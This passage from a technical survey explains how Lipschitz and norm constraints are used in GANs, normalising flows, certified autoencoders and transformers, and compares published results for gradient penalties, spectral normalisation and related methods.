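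They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient never has length above 1, so they added the following term to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1)^2\big], \qquad \hat x = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)G(z).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so each $\hat x$ lies on the line between a real and a generated image. They used $\lambda = 10$ throughout. The critic can't use batch normalisation, because its score for one image would then depend on the others in the batch.

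To test reliability, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet pictures. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score (defined below) exceeded a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 5, the gradient penalty succeeded with 189 architectures and the standard GAN with 42. At a threshold of 7, the counts were 109 and 6. The two methods also used different losses, and the gradient penalty runs used layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, so the penalty alone may not explain the whole difference. Gulrajani and colleagues also chose the set they drew the architectures from to show where their method worked well.

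The penalty acts only at the sampled points, and *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) criticises it for leaving large parts of the input space unchecked. Early in training, the generated images can be far from the real ones, and so can the points sampled between the two, so the critic's slope near the real images may go unpenalised.

In *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov object to the target gradient length of 1 and argue for a weaker penalty that enforces only the Lipschitz limit. Suppose the real samples are at 0 and 11 on a line and the generated ones at 1 and 10. The best plan matches 0 with 1 and 11 with 10, so the critic needs slope only in those two intervals and could be flat from 1 to 10 without any loss. But training pairs samples at random, so some sampled points will fall in the flat stretch, where Gulrajani's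 penalty is the full $\lambda$. A penalty that applies only to lengths above 1 is zero there. Petzka and colleagues support their argument with experiments on several datasets, whereas Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided penalty slightly better in early tests that they did not pursue fully.

Spectral normalisation acts on the weight matrices, so it doesn't depend on where the samples lie. It also avoids the extra computation of differentiating a gradient. Its weakness is that layer norms only loosely determine the slope of the whole network.

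| Method | What it limits | Where it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | The size of each weight | All inputs | The Lipschitz constant depends strongly on width and depth |
| Gradient penalty | The length of the critic's gradient | Points between real and generated samples | No control elsewhere, and more computation |
| Spectral normalisation | The largest singular value of each reshaped kernel | All inputs | The network's true constant can be well below or above the target |

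Even the gradient penalty may not enforce the constraint well. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* that standard methods failed to do so in their experiments. Their own method uses optimal transport theory to compute the critic and estimates the Wasserstein distance accurately, but they claim only competitive image quality. This suggests that a more accurate critic doesn't necessarily produce a better generator.

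### How Miyato and colleagues tested spectral normalisation

Miyato and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a more varied dataset whose images they used at 48 pixels wide. In the main comparison, every method except the Wasserstein versions used the ordinary GAN loss, so spectral normalisation did not rely on a Wasserstein objective. They evaluated the results with two scores computed using Inception, a trained image classifier.

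The Inception score is

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $p(y|x)$ holds the classifier's label probabilities for image $x$, $p(y)$ is their average over all generated images, and KL measures how far the first differs from the second. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary. If it is certain about every image and the labels are spread evenly over ten classes, the score is 10. If every image produces the same probabilities, the score is 1. A generator that repeated one perfect image per class would still score 10, so the measure misses a lack of variety within classes.

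The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It takes the classifier's final-layer features before the softmax and computes their means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $C$ for both sets:

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better. With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give an FID of 2. Miyato and colleagues estimated the FID from only 10,000 and 5,000 samples, so even real CIFAR-10 images scored 7.8 instead of 0. FIDs from papers that use different sample sizes are not directly comparable.

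They tried six settings of Adam, an optimiser that averages past gradients and scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001, the first momentum parameter was 0.5 or 0.9, and the second was 0.9 or 0.999. The generator received 100,000 updates, and the discriminator received one or five for each of them. Three settings came from earlier work, and the other three were deliberately aggressive, with a learning rate of 0.001. The Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty failed with all three aggressive settings on both datasets, while spectral normalisation was fairly robust. The table gives the results for each method's best setting.

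| Discriminator | CIFAR-10 Inception | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 Inception | STL-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty, ordinary loss | 6.93 | 37.7 | – | – |
| Gradient penalty, Wasserstein loss | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Batch normalisation | 6.27 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Layer normalisation | 7.19 | 33.9 | 7.61 | 75.6 |
| Weight normalisation | 6.84 | 34.7 | 7.16 | 73.4 |
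| Orthonormal regularisation | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |
| ResNet, orthonormal regularisation | 7.92 | 23.8 | 8.72 | 42.4 |
| ResNet, spectral normalisation | 8.22 | 21.7 | 9.10 | 40.1 |

Spectral normalisation clearly beat clipping, weight normalisation and the gradient penalty on CIFAR-10. The closest alternative was orthonormal regularisation, which pushes all singular values towards 1. In the standard network, orthonormal regularisation had the better FID on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and the better Inception score on STL-10. Doubling the number of updates on STL-10 brought the two Inception scores level, but orthonormal regularisation still had the lower FID, at 44.2 against 47.5 for spectral normalisation.

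Spectral normalisation performed better in every comparison using the ResNet, where both methods used a hinge loss. Its score of 8.22 also exceeds the 7.86 that Gulrajani and colleagues reported for a similar ResNet. Miyato's generator had twice as many feature maps, but the same widening made the gradient-penalty model worse, so a larger generator alone doesn't explain the gain.

Miyato and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet to produce images 128 pixels wide from a requested class. Training collapsed early both without normalisation and with layer normalisation. Networks with orthonormal regularisation stopped improving after about 20,000 updates, while those with spectral normalisation kept improving and reached an Inception score of 21.1. The researchers also measured the similarity between images of the same class, where a lower value means more variety. The value was 0.101 with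 spectral normalisation, compared with about 0.25 for an earlier model that used an auxiliary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, training with spectral normalisation took 10 to 20% longer than with weight normalisation but much less time than with a gradient penalty. The best setting on STL-10 used one discriminator update per generator update, so a spectrally normalised model finished twice the usual number of updates in less time than the gradient-penalty model took to finish the usual number.

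### What the normalisation does to the gradient

Spectral normalisation also changes how the weights learn. Let $\bar W = W/\sigma_1$ be the normalised matrix, $h$ the layer's input and $\delta$ the derivative of the discriminator's objective $V$ with respect to the layer's output $\bar Wh$. Miyato and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial W} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\delta h^\top] - \lambda\, u_1v_1^\top\Big), \qquad \lambda = \mathbb{E}[\delta^\top \bar W h],$$

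where the averages are over the current batch, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the leading singular vectors. The first term is the gradient for an ordinary layer. The second is the adaptive penalty on the leading singular direction mentioned earlier. Its weight $\lambda$ is positive when a larger layer output would raise the objective, which is when training would enlarge an ordinary layer's weights.

For example, let $W$ be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so that $\bar W$ has entries 1 and 0.5. Suppose the ordinary gradient is the identity matrix, which would raise both entries equally. Then $\lambda = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, and the gradient for $W$ is diagonal with entries −0.25 and 0.5. A gradient ascent step therefore lowers the larger singular value and raises the smaller one, which spreads the layer's sensitivity over more directions.

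This gradient is always perpendicular to $W$, because multiplying $W$ by a constant leaves $\bar W$ unchanged. In the example, $2 \times (-0.25) + 1 \times 0.5 = 0$. As with weight normalisation, plain gradient steps can therefore only lengthen the stored weights, which tends to make later changes to $\bar W$ smaller. This may be one reason why spectral normalisation still worked with the aggressive settings. The experiments used Adam, which rescales the gradient, so the argument holds only approximately for them.

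Another experiment suggests that this change in training matters even without the norm limit. Miyato and colleagues added spectral normalisation to a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, but multiplied each normalised matrix by a learned number, so its norm could take any value. On CIFAR-10, the Inception score rose from 6.68 to 7.20, the FID fell from 40.1 to 32.0, and the discriminator overfitted less. In a ResNet of the same size, the Inception score rose only from 7.80 to 7.85.

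### Lin, Sekar and Fanti's explanation

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, explain spectral normalization by its effect on the gradients with respect to the weights, which determine how the discriminator learns. The Lipschitz constant instead bounds the gradient with respect to the input. If every layer has spectral norm at most 1 and the activations are 1-Lipschitz, the gradient with respect to any one layer's normalised weights has norm at most $\|x\|_2$, and the gradient for all $L$ layers together has norm at most $\sqrt L\,\|x\|_2$.

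The proof multiplies the length of the layer's input, which the earlier layers can't increase beyond $\|x\|_2$, by the length of the signal that backpropagation returns from the output, which the later layers can't increase above 1. A small Lipschitz constant for the whole network doesn't guarantee small weight gradients. If two layers have norms 100 and 0.01, their product is 1, but the second layer's weight gradient can be as large as $100\|x\|_2$. Lin and colleagues prove that equal norms give the smallest total gradient for a given product of norms, under a condition that approximately held in their trained networks.

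Gradients can also vanish, either because large weights push the activations or the loss into a flat region, or because small weights shrink every signal. LeCun's initialisation method avoids both by giving weights a variance of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit. Lin and colleagues show that spectral normalisation has a similar effect. For an $m \times n$ matrix with independent entries from a symmetric distribution, dividing by the spectral norm gives each entry a variance of at most $1/\max(m,n)$.

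After normalisation, none of the $\min(m,n)$ singular values exceeds 1, so the squared entries add up to at most $\min(m,n)$. Dividing by the number of entries, $mn$, gives the upper bound of $1/\max(m,n)$. For Gaussian entries, Lin and colleagues prove that the variance can't fall below this value by more than a logarithmic factor, up to a constant. For instance, a $3\times3$ kernel with 256 input and 256 output channels reshapes to a $256 \times 2{,}304$ matrix, and each output has 2,304 inputs. With random Gaussian weights, the normalised variance is about $1/4{,}096$, a little over half of LeCun's value. The theorem covers only random weights, but the upper bound also held throughout training on CIFAR-10.

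This explanation accounts for the surprisingly poor results of strict normalisation on CIFAR-10. Strict normalisation divides the weights by the true norm of the convolution instead of the norm of the reshaped kernel, and it led to vanishing gradients and a lower Inception score. The true norm is at least as large as the reshaped one, so strict normalisation leaves smaller weights. When Lin and colleagues multiplied the strictly normalised weights by 1.75, the scores, gradients and weight variances became similar to those of the reshaped version. Over seven convolutional layers, that factor raises the guaranteed Lipschitz bound from 1 to about 50.

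They then proposed two changes. Bidirectional normalisation divides a kernel by the average of two norms, one taken after reshaping the kernel by output channel and the other by input channel, to control signals passing in both directions. Scaling multiplies the result by a constant chosen for the dataset. The table gives means over five training runs, or three for the new methods on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 Inception | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 FID | CelebA FID | ImageNet Inception | ImageNet FID |
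|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 7.12 | 31.43 | 44.35 | 9.43 | 12.84 | 75.06 |
| With scaling | 7.38 | 29.31 | 43.52 | 8.50 | 12.84 | 73.21 |
| Bidirectional | 7.54 | 26.94 | 42.98 | 9.05 | 1.77 | 265.20 |
| Bidirectional with scaling | 7.54 | 26.94 | 42.90 | 9.05 | 13.23 | 69.04 |

The combined method improved on spectral normalisation for every dataset. The bidirectional version failed on ImageNet but recovered with scaling, which again shows how much the size of the weights matters. Part of the advantage over spectral normalisation may come from tuning an extra constant. Lin and colleagues also found two separate ranges of good constants, which their theory does not explain. They left orthonormal regularisation out of their main comparison on the grounds that spectral normalisation had already beaten it, although Miyato's results were mixed.

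### What remains of the Lipschitz explanation

These results make it unlikely that spectral normalisation works because it holds the Lipschitz constant at 1. The popular version does not enforce that limit, and the version that does needs a correction that breaks it. The discriminator's actual slope can also be much smaller than 1. Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, compared the scores of random pairs of generated images and found that the largest ratio of score change to image distance stayed around 0.08. The layer norms are therefore a poor guide to the scores on typical images, although the slope may be steeper in directions that random pairs miss.

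Limiting the discriminator's slope could still help. With a limit of 0.08, the scores of two images ten units apart differ by at most 0.8. If the scores also stay close to zero, the loss is nearly linear in them, and the discriminator behaves somewhat like a Wasserstein critic.

Tanaka makes this connection precise for the usual losses. For any score $f$, $-\log(1+e^{-f}) \le f$ and $-\log(1+e^{f}) \le -f$. Averaging the first inequality over real images and the second over generated ones, then adding the results, shows that the usual discriminator objective is at most the difference in average scores. If the discriminator is $K$-Lipschitz, that difference is at most $KW$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Training the discriminator therefore raises a lower bound on $KW$, though the bound can be loose.

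He also used trained discriminators to improve the output of trained generators. His algorithm adjusts the noise vector to raise the discriminator's score while penalising the distance moved. This lowered the FID of a spectrally normalised GAN on CIFAR-10 from 20.74 to 15.78. The discriminator had evidently learned a useful direction for improving images without a Wasserstein loss, although any discriminator that recognises realistic images might help.

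Lin and colleagues say that gradient control is probably not the only reason spectral normalisation succeeds, and the evidence supports their caution. Spectral normalisation changes the slope, the size of the weights and the direction of the updates at the same time. The scaling experiments separate the effects of slope and weight size from the effect of a strict limit of 1, but not from each other.

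### Larger comparisons and training collapse

In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2019), Kurach, Lucic and colleagues ran a broader comparison, varying the loss, the architecture, and the normalisation or penalty, and tuning the optimiser settings for each. They recommended the non-saturating loss ($-\log D$) with spectral normalisation as the default for a new dataset. Gradient penalties could also improve the images, but took more computation and needed a careful balance between the loss and the penalty. They suggested combining spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty when more computation is available. This supports Miyato's practical claim better than the original experiments do, because it comes from researchers who did not invent the method.

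Spectral normalisation did not solve the stability problem at larger scale. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan applied it to both networks in BigGAN (2018), which raised the best Inception score on ImageNet at 128 pixels from about 52 to 166. Training still collapsed eventually, so they used a model saved before the collapse.

They tracked the three largest singular values of every weight matrix to find a warning sign of training collapse. In some generator layers, typically the first, the largest singular value grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Limiting this value directly prevented the explosion but not the collapse, so its growth was a symptom or at most one of several causes. The discriminator's singular values were noisy and jumped at the collapse instead of exploding.

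A sufficiently strong constraint on the discriminator prevented collapse but greatly reduced the Inception score. Brock and colleagues used the R1 penalty, which penalises the discriminator's squared gradient length at real images. At the standard strength of 10, training was stable, but the score fell by 45%. At a strength of 1, the weakest that avoided collapse, it still fell by 20%. Dropout and other ways of restraining the discriminator led to similar trade-offs. For that architecture, it was better to let training collapse late than to constrain the discriminator enough to prevent it.

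### The return of gradient penalties

Later work made gradient penalties far more effective. The R1 penalty pushes the discriminator's slope towards 0, instead of towards 1 as the penalty in the Wasserstein GAN does. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin explained in 2018 why this helps, using a GAN with one weight in each network. The real data are all at 0, the generator's only output is $\theta$, and the discriminator's score is $\psi x$. With a Wasserstein loss and very small steps, $\theta$ changes at rate $\psi$ and $\psi$ at rate $-\theta$, so the pair $(\theta, \psi)$ circles the solution $(0, 0)$ forever.

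Capping the slope at 1 doesn't fix this. If training starts at $\theta = 0.5$ and $\psi = 0$, the slope never exceeds 0.5, so the cap never takes effect. R1 with strength $\gamma$ changes the rate for $\psi$ to $-\theta - \gamma\psi$, and this damping makes the pair spiral in to the solution. At the solution, a penalty that pushes the slope towards 1 gives the discriminator a slope that moves the generator away from the data. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows that a Lipschitz limit can prevent extreme gradients without making training converge.

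*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with R3GAN, which applies R1 at real images and the same penalty, called R2, at generated ones. Its loss compares the scores of real and generated images in pairs, which discourages the generator from covering only some kinds of image. The networks contain no normalisation layers. Huang and colleagues prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a solution, and report FIDs of 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 pixels. These compare well with the FIDs of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many steps. The architecture also changed substantially, so these FIDs don't measure the effect of the penalties alone.

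Discriminators are now also useful for speeding up diffusion models. In adversarial distillation, a network that starts from a trained diffusion model learns to produce a sample in one or a few steps, and a discriminator compares its output with real data. The discriminator is often as large as the generator, and differentiating its gradient is then difficult with standard software for training large models. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes a substitute that compares the scores of a real sample with and without a little noise:

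$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[(D(x + s\xi) - D(x))^2\big] \approx s^2\,\|\nabla D(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $s$ is small. The penalty thus approximates R1 without needing the gradient of a gradient, and training collapsed without it. A 2025 successor for interactive video, *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training*, combined R3GAN's paired loss with approximations of both R1 and R2. These methods make the discriminator flat near the samples and leave its layer norms and its global Lipschitz constant free.

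## Norm constraints in flows, autoencoders and transformers

Outside adversarial training, researchers have used norm constraints to make networks invertible, to certify the reconstructions of autoencoders, and to keep transformers stable during training. A mild limit on each block is enough to make a network invertible, and it reduces classifiers' accuracy only slightly. Language models have been much harder to constrain, and so far they have matched the accuracy of unconstrained models only with Lipschitz bounds too large to give any useful guarantee.

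### Invertible residual networks

A residual block computes $F(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ stands for the block's layers. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, proved that $F$ has an inverse whenever the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $g$ is below 1. There is no formula for the inverse, but a short iteration recovers the input from an output $y$:

$$x_0 = y, \qquad x_{i+1} = y - g(x_i).$$

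Each step multiplies the distance to the true input by at most $L$, so the error shrinks exponentially when $L < 1$. For example, if $g(x) = 0.5|x|$, then $L = 0.5$ and the input 2 produces the output 3. Starting from 3, the iteration gives 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.06 and 1.97. If $g(x) = 2|x|$, the inputs 1 and −3 both produce 3, so no method can recover the original input from the output. The condition $L < 1$ is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary, since $g(x) = 2x$ has constant 2 and $x + g(x) = 3x$ is still easy to invert.

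The condition also limits the factor by which a block scales distances to between $1 - L$ and $1 + L$. The example reaches both limits, with slope 1.5 for positive inputs and 0.5 for negative ones. The blocks that Behrmann and colleagues used for images contain three convolutions, each with a norm of at most $c$, so $L$ is at most $c^3$. With $c = 0.9$, a block can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 1.73, so stretching it a hundredfold takes at least 9 blocks, compared with at least 40 when $c = 0.5$.

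They compared classifiers with and without the limit. The table gives test error in percent.

| Dataset | No limit | $c = 0.9$ | $c = 0.7$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.69 | 6.78 | 6.93 | 8.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.97 | 24.58 | 25.99 | 29.45 |

At $c = 0.9$, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by only 0.1 points, far less than in the certified classifiers discussed earlier, but the constraint is also far weaker. The CIFAR networks have 54 residual blocks, and $1.73^{54}$ is about 7 trillion, so a network can satisfy the limit in every block and still be extremely sensitive to its input. Behrmann and colleagues say their limits could plausibly help against adversarial perturbations, but their experiments concern invertibility, classification and density estimation.

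Invertibility requires the limit to hold for the true convolution, so Behrmann and colleagues ran power iteration on it directly and checked the trained layers with the Fourier method. Running the inverse iteration for 5 to 20 steps left no visible error. The iteration failed on unconstrained networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though it happened to work on one trained on digits.

### Densities from invertible networks

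An invertible network can serve as a normalising flow, a generative model that assigns a probability density to every image. The network $F$ maps images to vectors $z$ with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. To generate an image, one draws a random $z$ and applies the inverse. The density of an image $x$ is

$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_z(F(x)) + \ln|\det J_F(x)|,$$

where $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$, and its determinant measures how much $F$ expands volume near $x$. An exact determinant takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for $d$ inputs. The norm constraint helps here too, because a power series for the logarithm converges when the norm of $J_g$ is below 1:

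$$\ln\det(I + J_g) = \mathrm{tr}(J_g) - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J_g^2)}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(J_g^3)}{3} - \dots$$

Behrmann and colleagues estimated the traces with random vectors and stopped after a fixed number of terms. Stopping early biases the result. In one dimension with $J_g = 0.5$, the true value is 0.405 and five terms give 0.407. With $J_g = 0.9$, the true value is 0.642 and five terms give 0.692. The bias therefore tends to grow as a block's slope approaches the limit set by the constraint.

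Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, removed this bias by stopping the series at random and dividing each term by the probability of reaching it. The estimate is then correct on average, though individual estimates can vary a lot. If the algorithm continues after each term with probability one half, the estimate in the one-dimensional example has finite variance for $J_g = 0.5$ but infinite variance for $J_g = 0.9$, where the division enlarges the terms faster than the powers shrink them. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) also describes situations in which the variance should grow without bound. Chen and colleagues report that they did not have to tune the stopping probabilities, but computing time and memory vary from one estimate to the next.

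Researchers score densities in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one colour value, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the invertible residual network scored 3.45, compared with 3.35 for Glow and 3.40 for FFJORD, two other flows of the time. The benchmark site Wizwand lists 3.28 for the residual flows of Chen and colleagues, who claimed the best densities among flows in 2019. It also lists a Fréchet inception distance of about 46 for their images, much worse than the 21.7 that Miyato and colleagues had reported for a spectrally normalised GAN a year earlier. Sample sizes may differ, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap, which suggests that a good density score did not guarantee realistic images.

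Residual flows had a clearer advantage as classifiers. Glow obtains its inverse by splitting the input into parts and transforming one part at a time. Behrmann and colleagues trained Glow to classify CIFAR-10 and got an error above 12%, compared with 8.0% for an invertible residual network of similar depth and width.

### Certified reconstructions

A variational autoencoder has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a Gaussian distribution over short codes, with mean $\mu(x)$ and a vector of standard deviations $\sigma(x)$. The decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution into a reconstruction of $x$. An attacker can look for a small perturbation of $x$ that makes the reconstruction resemble a different image. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) limits the effect of such perturbations by constraining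 the Lipschitz constants of both networks.

Because the code is random, two reconstructions of the same image already differ slightly. The certificate therefore guarantees that the reconstructions of $x$ and $x + \delta$ lie within a distance $r$ of each other with probability greater than $q$.

Suppose the decoder has constant $a$, the encoder's mean has constant $b$, and $\sigma$ is fixed in advance. The perturbation moves the mean by at most $b\|\delta\|_2$, and Barrett and colleagues allow a further $4\|\sigma\|_2^2$ for the random draws. The expected squared distance between the two codes is then at most $b^2\|\delta\|_2^2 + 4\|\sigma\|_2^2$, and the decoder multiplies it by at most $a^2$. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average $m$ reaches $r^2$ with probability at most $m/r^2$. This gives the guarantee for every perturbation shorter than

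$$\frac1b\sqrt{(1-q)\frac{r^2}{a^2} - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}.$$

For $r = 4$, $q = 0.5$ and $\|\sigma\|_2 = 0.5$, the certified radius is 2.65 if both constants are 1, and 0.5 if both are 2. If both are 3, the quantity under the root is negative and the formula gives no certified radius. The theorem also includes a second bound, based on the tail of the chi-squared distribution, which is tighter in some cases. The first bound is somewhat conservative, since two independent draws contribute only $2\|\sigma\|_2^2$ to the expected squared distance.

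All the quantities in the formula are design choices, so the radius is known before training and applies to every input. In tests on handwritten digits, the Lipschitz constants affected the estimated radius much more than $\sigma$ did. Barrett and colleagues also show examples in which perturbations of length up to 3 badly distort a standard autoencoder's reconstructions but not those of a constrained one.

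The constraint can reduce the quality of the reconstructions. Without the random noise, two images a distance $D$ apart have reconstructions at most $abD$ apart, so by the triangle inequality their reconstruction errors must add up to at least $(1 - ab)D$. If $ab = 0.5$ and the images are 4 apart, the errors add up to at least 2. Choosing $ab \ge 1$ removes this lower bound on the errors but gives a smaller certified radius. The certificate does not measure quality, because a decoder that returned the same grey image for every input would be perfectly stable.

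### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

According to Brau and colleagues, attention, the central operation of a transformer, is the only standard layer without a finite Lipschitz constant. A transformer represents text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a character or a piece of a word). Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence. To compute the weights, it applies trained linear maps to the vectors, takes dot products between the results, and applies a softmax.

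The softmax is not the problem, since its constant is only 1/2. The difficulty is that the input appears twice, once in the weights and once in the values being averaged, so widely spread values make a small change in the weights matter a great deal. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves that no finite constant exists, and three one-dimensional tokens are enough to see why. Let their values be $0$, $s$ and $-s$, and let the weight of token $j$ in the average for token $i$ be proportional to $e^{x_i x_j}$. At zero, the first token weights all three equally, and the slope of its output with respect to its own value is $1/3$ plus the variance of the three values:

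$$\frac13 + \frac{2s^2}{3}.$$

For $s = 10$ the slope is 67, so moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its output from 0 to 0.67. For $s = 100$ the slope is about 6,667. Restricting the inputs to a fixed range makes the constant finite, but the constant then depends on that range, and each layer's range depends on the layers before it.

One remedy is L2 attention, in which the attention weight falls exponentially with the squared distance between two transformed tokens, so a token far away has almost no influence. In the example, the weights of the tokens at $\pm s$ become proportional to $e^{-s^2}$, which shrinks much faster than $s^2$ grows. The proof also requires the same linear map for both tokens, whereas ordinary attention uses separate query and key maps. Under these conditions, the $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz bound grows only roughly logarithmically with the sequence length. For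 one-dimensional tokens, excluding the factors for the weight matrices, it rises from about 11.5 at 100 tokens to 18.7 at 1,000. The bound for the Euclidean norm has an additional factor of the square root of the sequence length.

The remedy was tested on a small character-level language task with a fixed learning rate. The table gives the best test loss at several depths.

| Attention | 2 layers | 6 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 18 layers |
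|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.021 | 1.025 | failed | failed |
| L2, shared map | 1.168 | 1.023 | 1.019 | 1.008 | 1.034 |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.103 | 1.072 | 1.060 | 1.031 |

Dividing by the bound makes the attention branch a contraction, so its residual connection is invertible for the same reason as in the networks of Behrmann and colleagues. This division clearly hurts the performance of shallow networks, but adding depth recovers most of the lost performance. Both L2 versions trained at depths where dot-product attention failed, which supports a claim about stability, but the experiments did not measure resistance to attacks.

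### Limiting weight norms with Muon

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced norm limits throughout the training of transformers with up to 145 million parameters. Their results depend strongly on the optimiser. Muon replaces each update with a matrix whose singular values are all nearly equal, so the norm of the update is at most the learning rate $\eta$. The more common AdamW does not guarantee this bound.

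Ordinary weight decay puts a hard limit on the weight norm when the size of each update is bounded. With decay strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies the norm by $1 - \lambda\eta$ and then adds at most $\eta$, so a norm that starts below $1/\lambda$ stays below it. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.02$, a norm of 10 shrinks to 9.98, and the update can bring it back to 10 at most.

Newhouse and colleagues also propose spectral soft capping, which approximates the capping described earlier without computing the singular values. It applies two polynomials to the weight matrix, and these change each singular value $s$ as follows:

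$$s \;\to\; s - \alpha s^3 \;\to\; (s - \alpha s^3) + \alpha(s - \alpha s^3)^3.$$

The cubic terms cancel, which leaves a reduction of about $3\alpha^2 s^5$. Because of the fifth power, large singular values shrink noticeably and small ones hardly at all. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a value of 1.03 falls to 0.999, while 0.3 falls only to 0.2999. Before each correction, the algorithm computes the smallest $\alpha$ that offsets the largest possible update, so the norm provably never exceeds its limit in exact arithmetic.

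Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 perceptrons on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare. In both, weight decay and spectral normalisation achieved lower loss at a smaller Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. With Muon, spectral normalisation and capping gave the best trade-offs between loss and Lipschitz bound.

Their robustness test, mentioned in the section on attacks, compared two perceptrons that each classified about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. One used Muon with soft capping and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other used AdamW with weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. Under Euclidean attacks on 2,000 test images, the first network stayed more accurate as the perturbations grew, and its confidence in the correct class fell more slowly.

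These bounds measure vectors by their root mean square, which is Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, so they need converting before they can be compared with the Euclidean constants in earlier sections. For 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, the equivalent Euclidean bounds are about 0.87 and 435, and the ratio between the networks is still 501. A smaller bound could reflect smaller scores, so accuracy under attack is better evidence of robustness. The experiment compares only one pair of networks, which differ in both optimiser and constraint, so it does not isolate the effect of the norm limit.

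### Small bounds and accurate language models

To give the whole transformer a finite bound, Newhouse and colleagues removed its normalisation layers and changed two other components. For a network with $N$ residual connections, each one became a weighted average, as in Parseval networks but with fixed weights:

$$x \;\to\; \frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x).$$

If every block has constant 3 and $N = 24$, the bound is 6.8, while ordinary sums would give $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion.

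In attention, they divided the dot products by the vector length $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. Attention is then 1-Lipschitz as long as the query, key and value vectors have a root mean square of at most 1, with changes measured by the largest root mean square over tokens. But the scaled dot products then all lie between −1 and 1, so in a sequence of 1,000 tokens no single token can receive more than about 0.7% of the weight. A head therefore cannot pick out one earlier word unless its inputs or weights exceed the limits.

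A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached a validation loss of 1.29 with a bound below 2, and 1.20 with a bound of about 6. The published baseline had a loss of 1.47, but it used a different optimiser, and Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been tuned carefully.

Internet text was much harder. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. LipsFormer is an earlier Lipschitz transformer that constrains its weights only at the start of training.

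| Model | Limit on each weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none during training | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Soft capping | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

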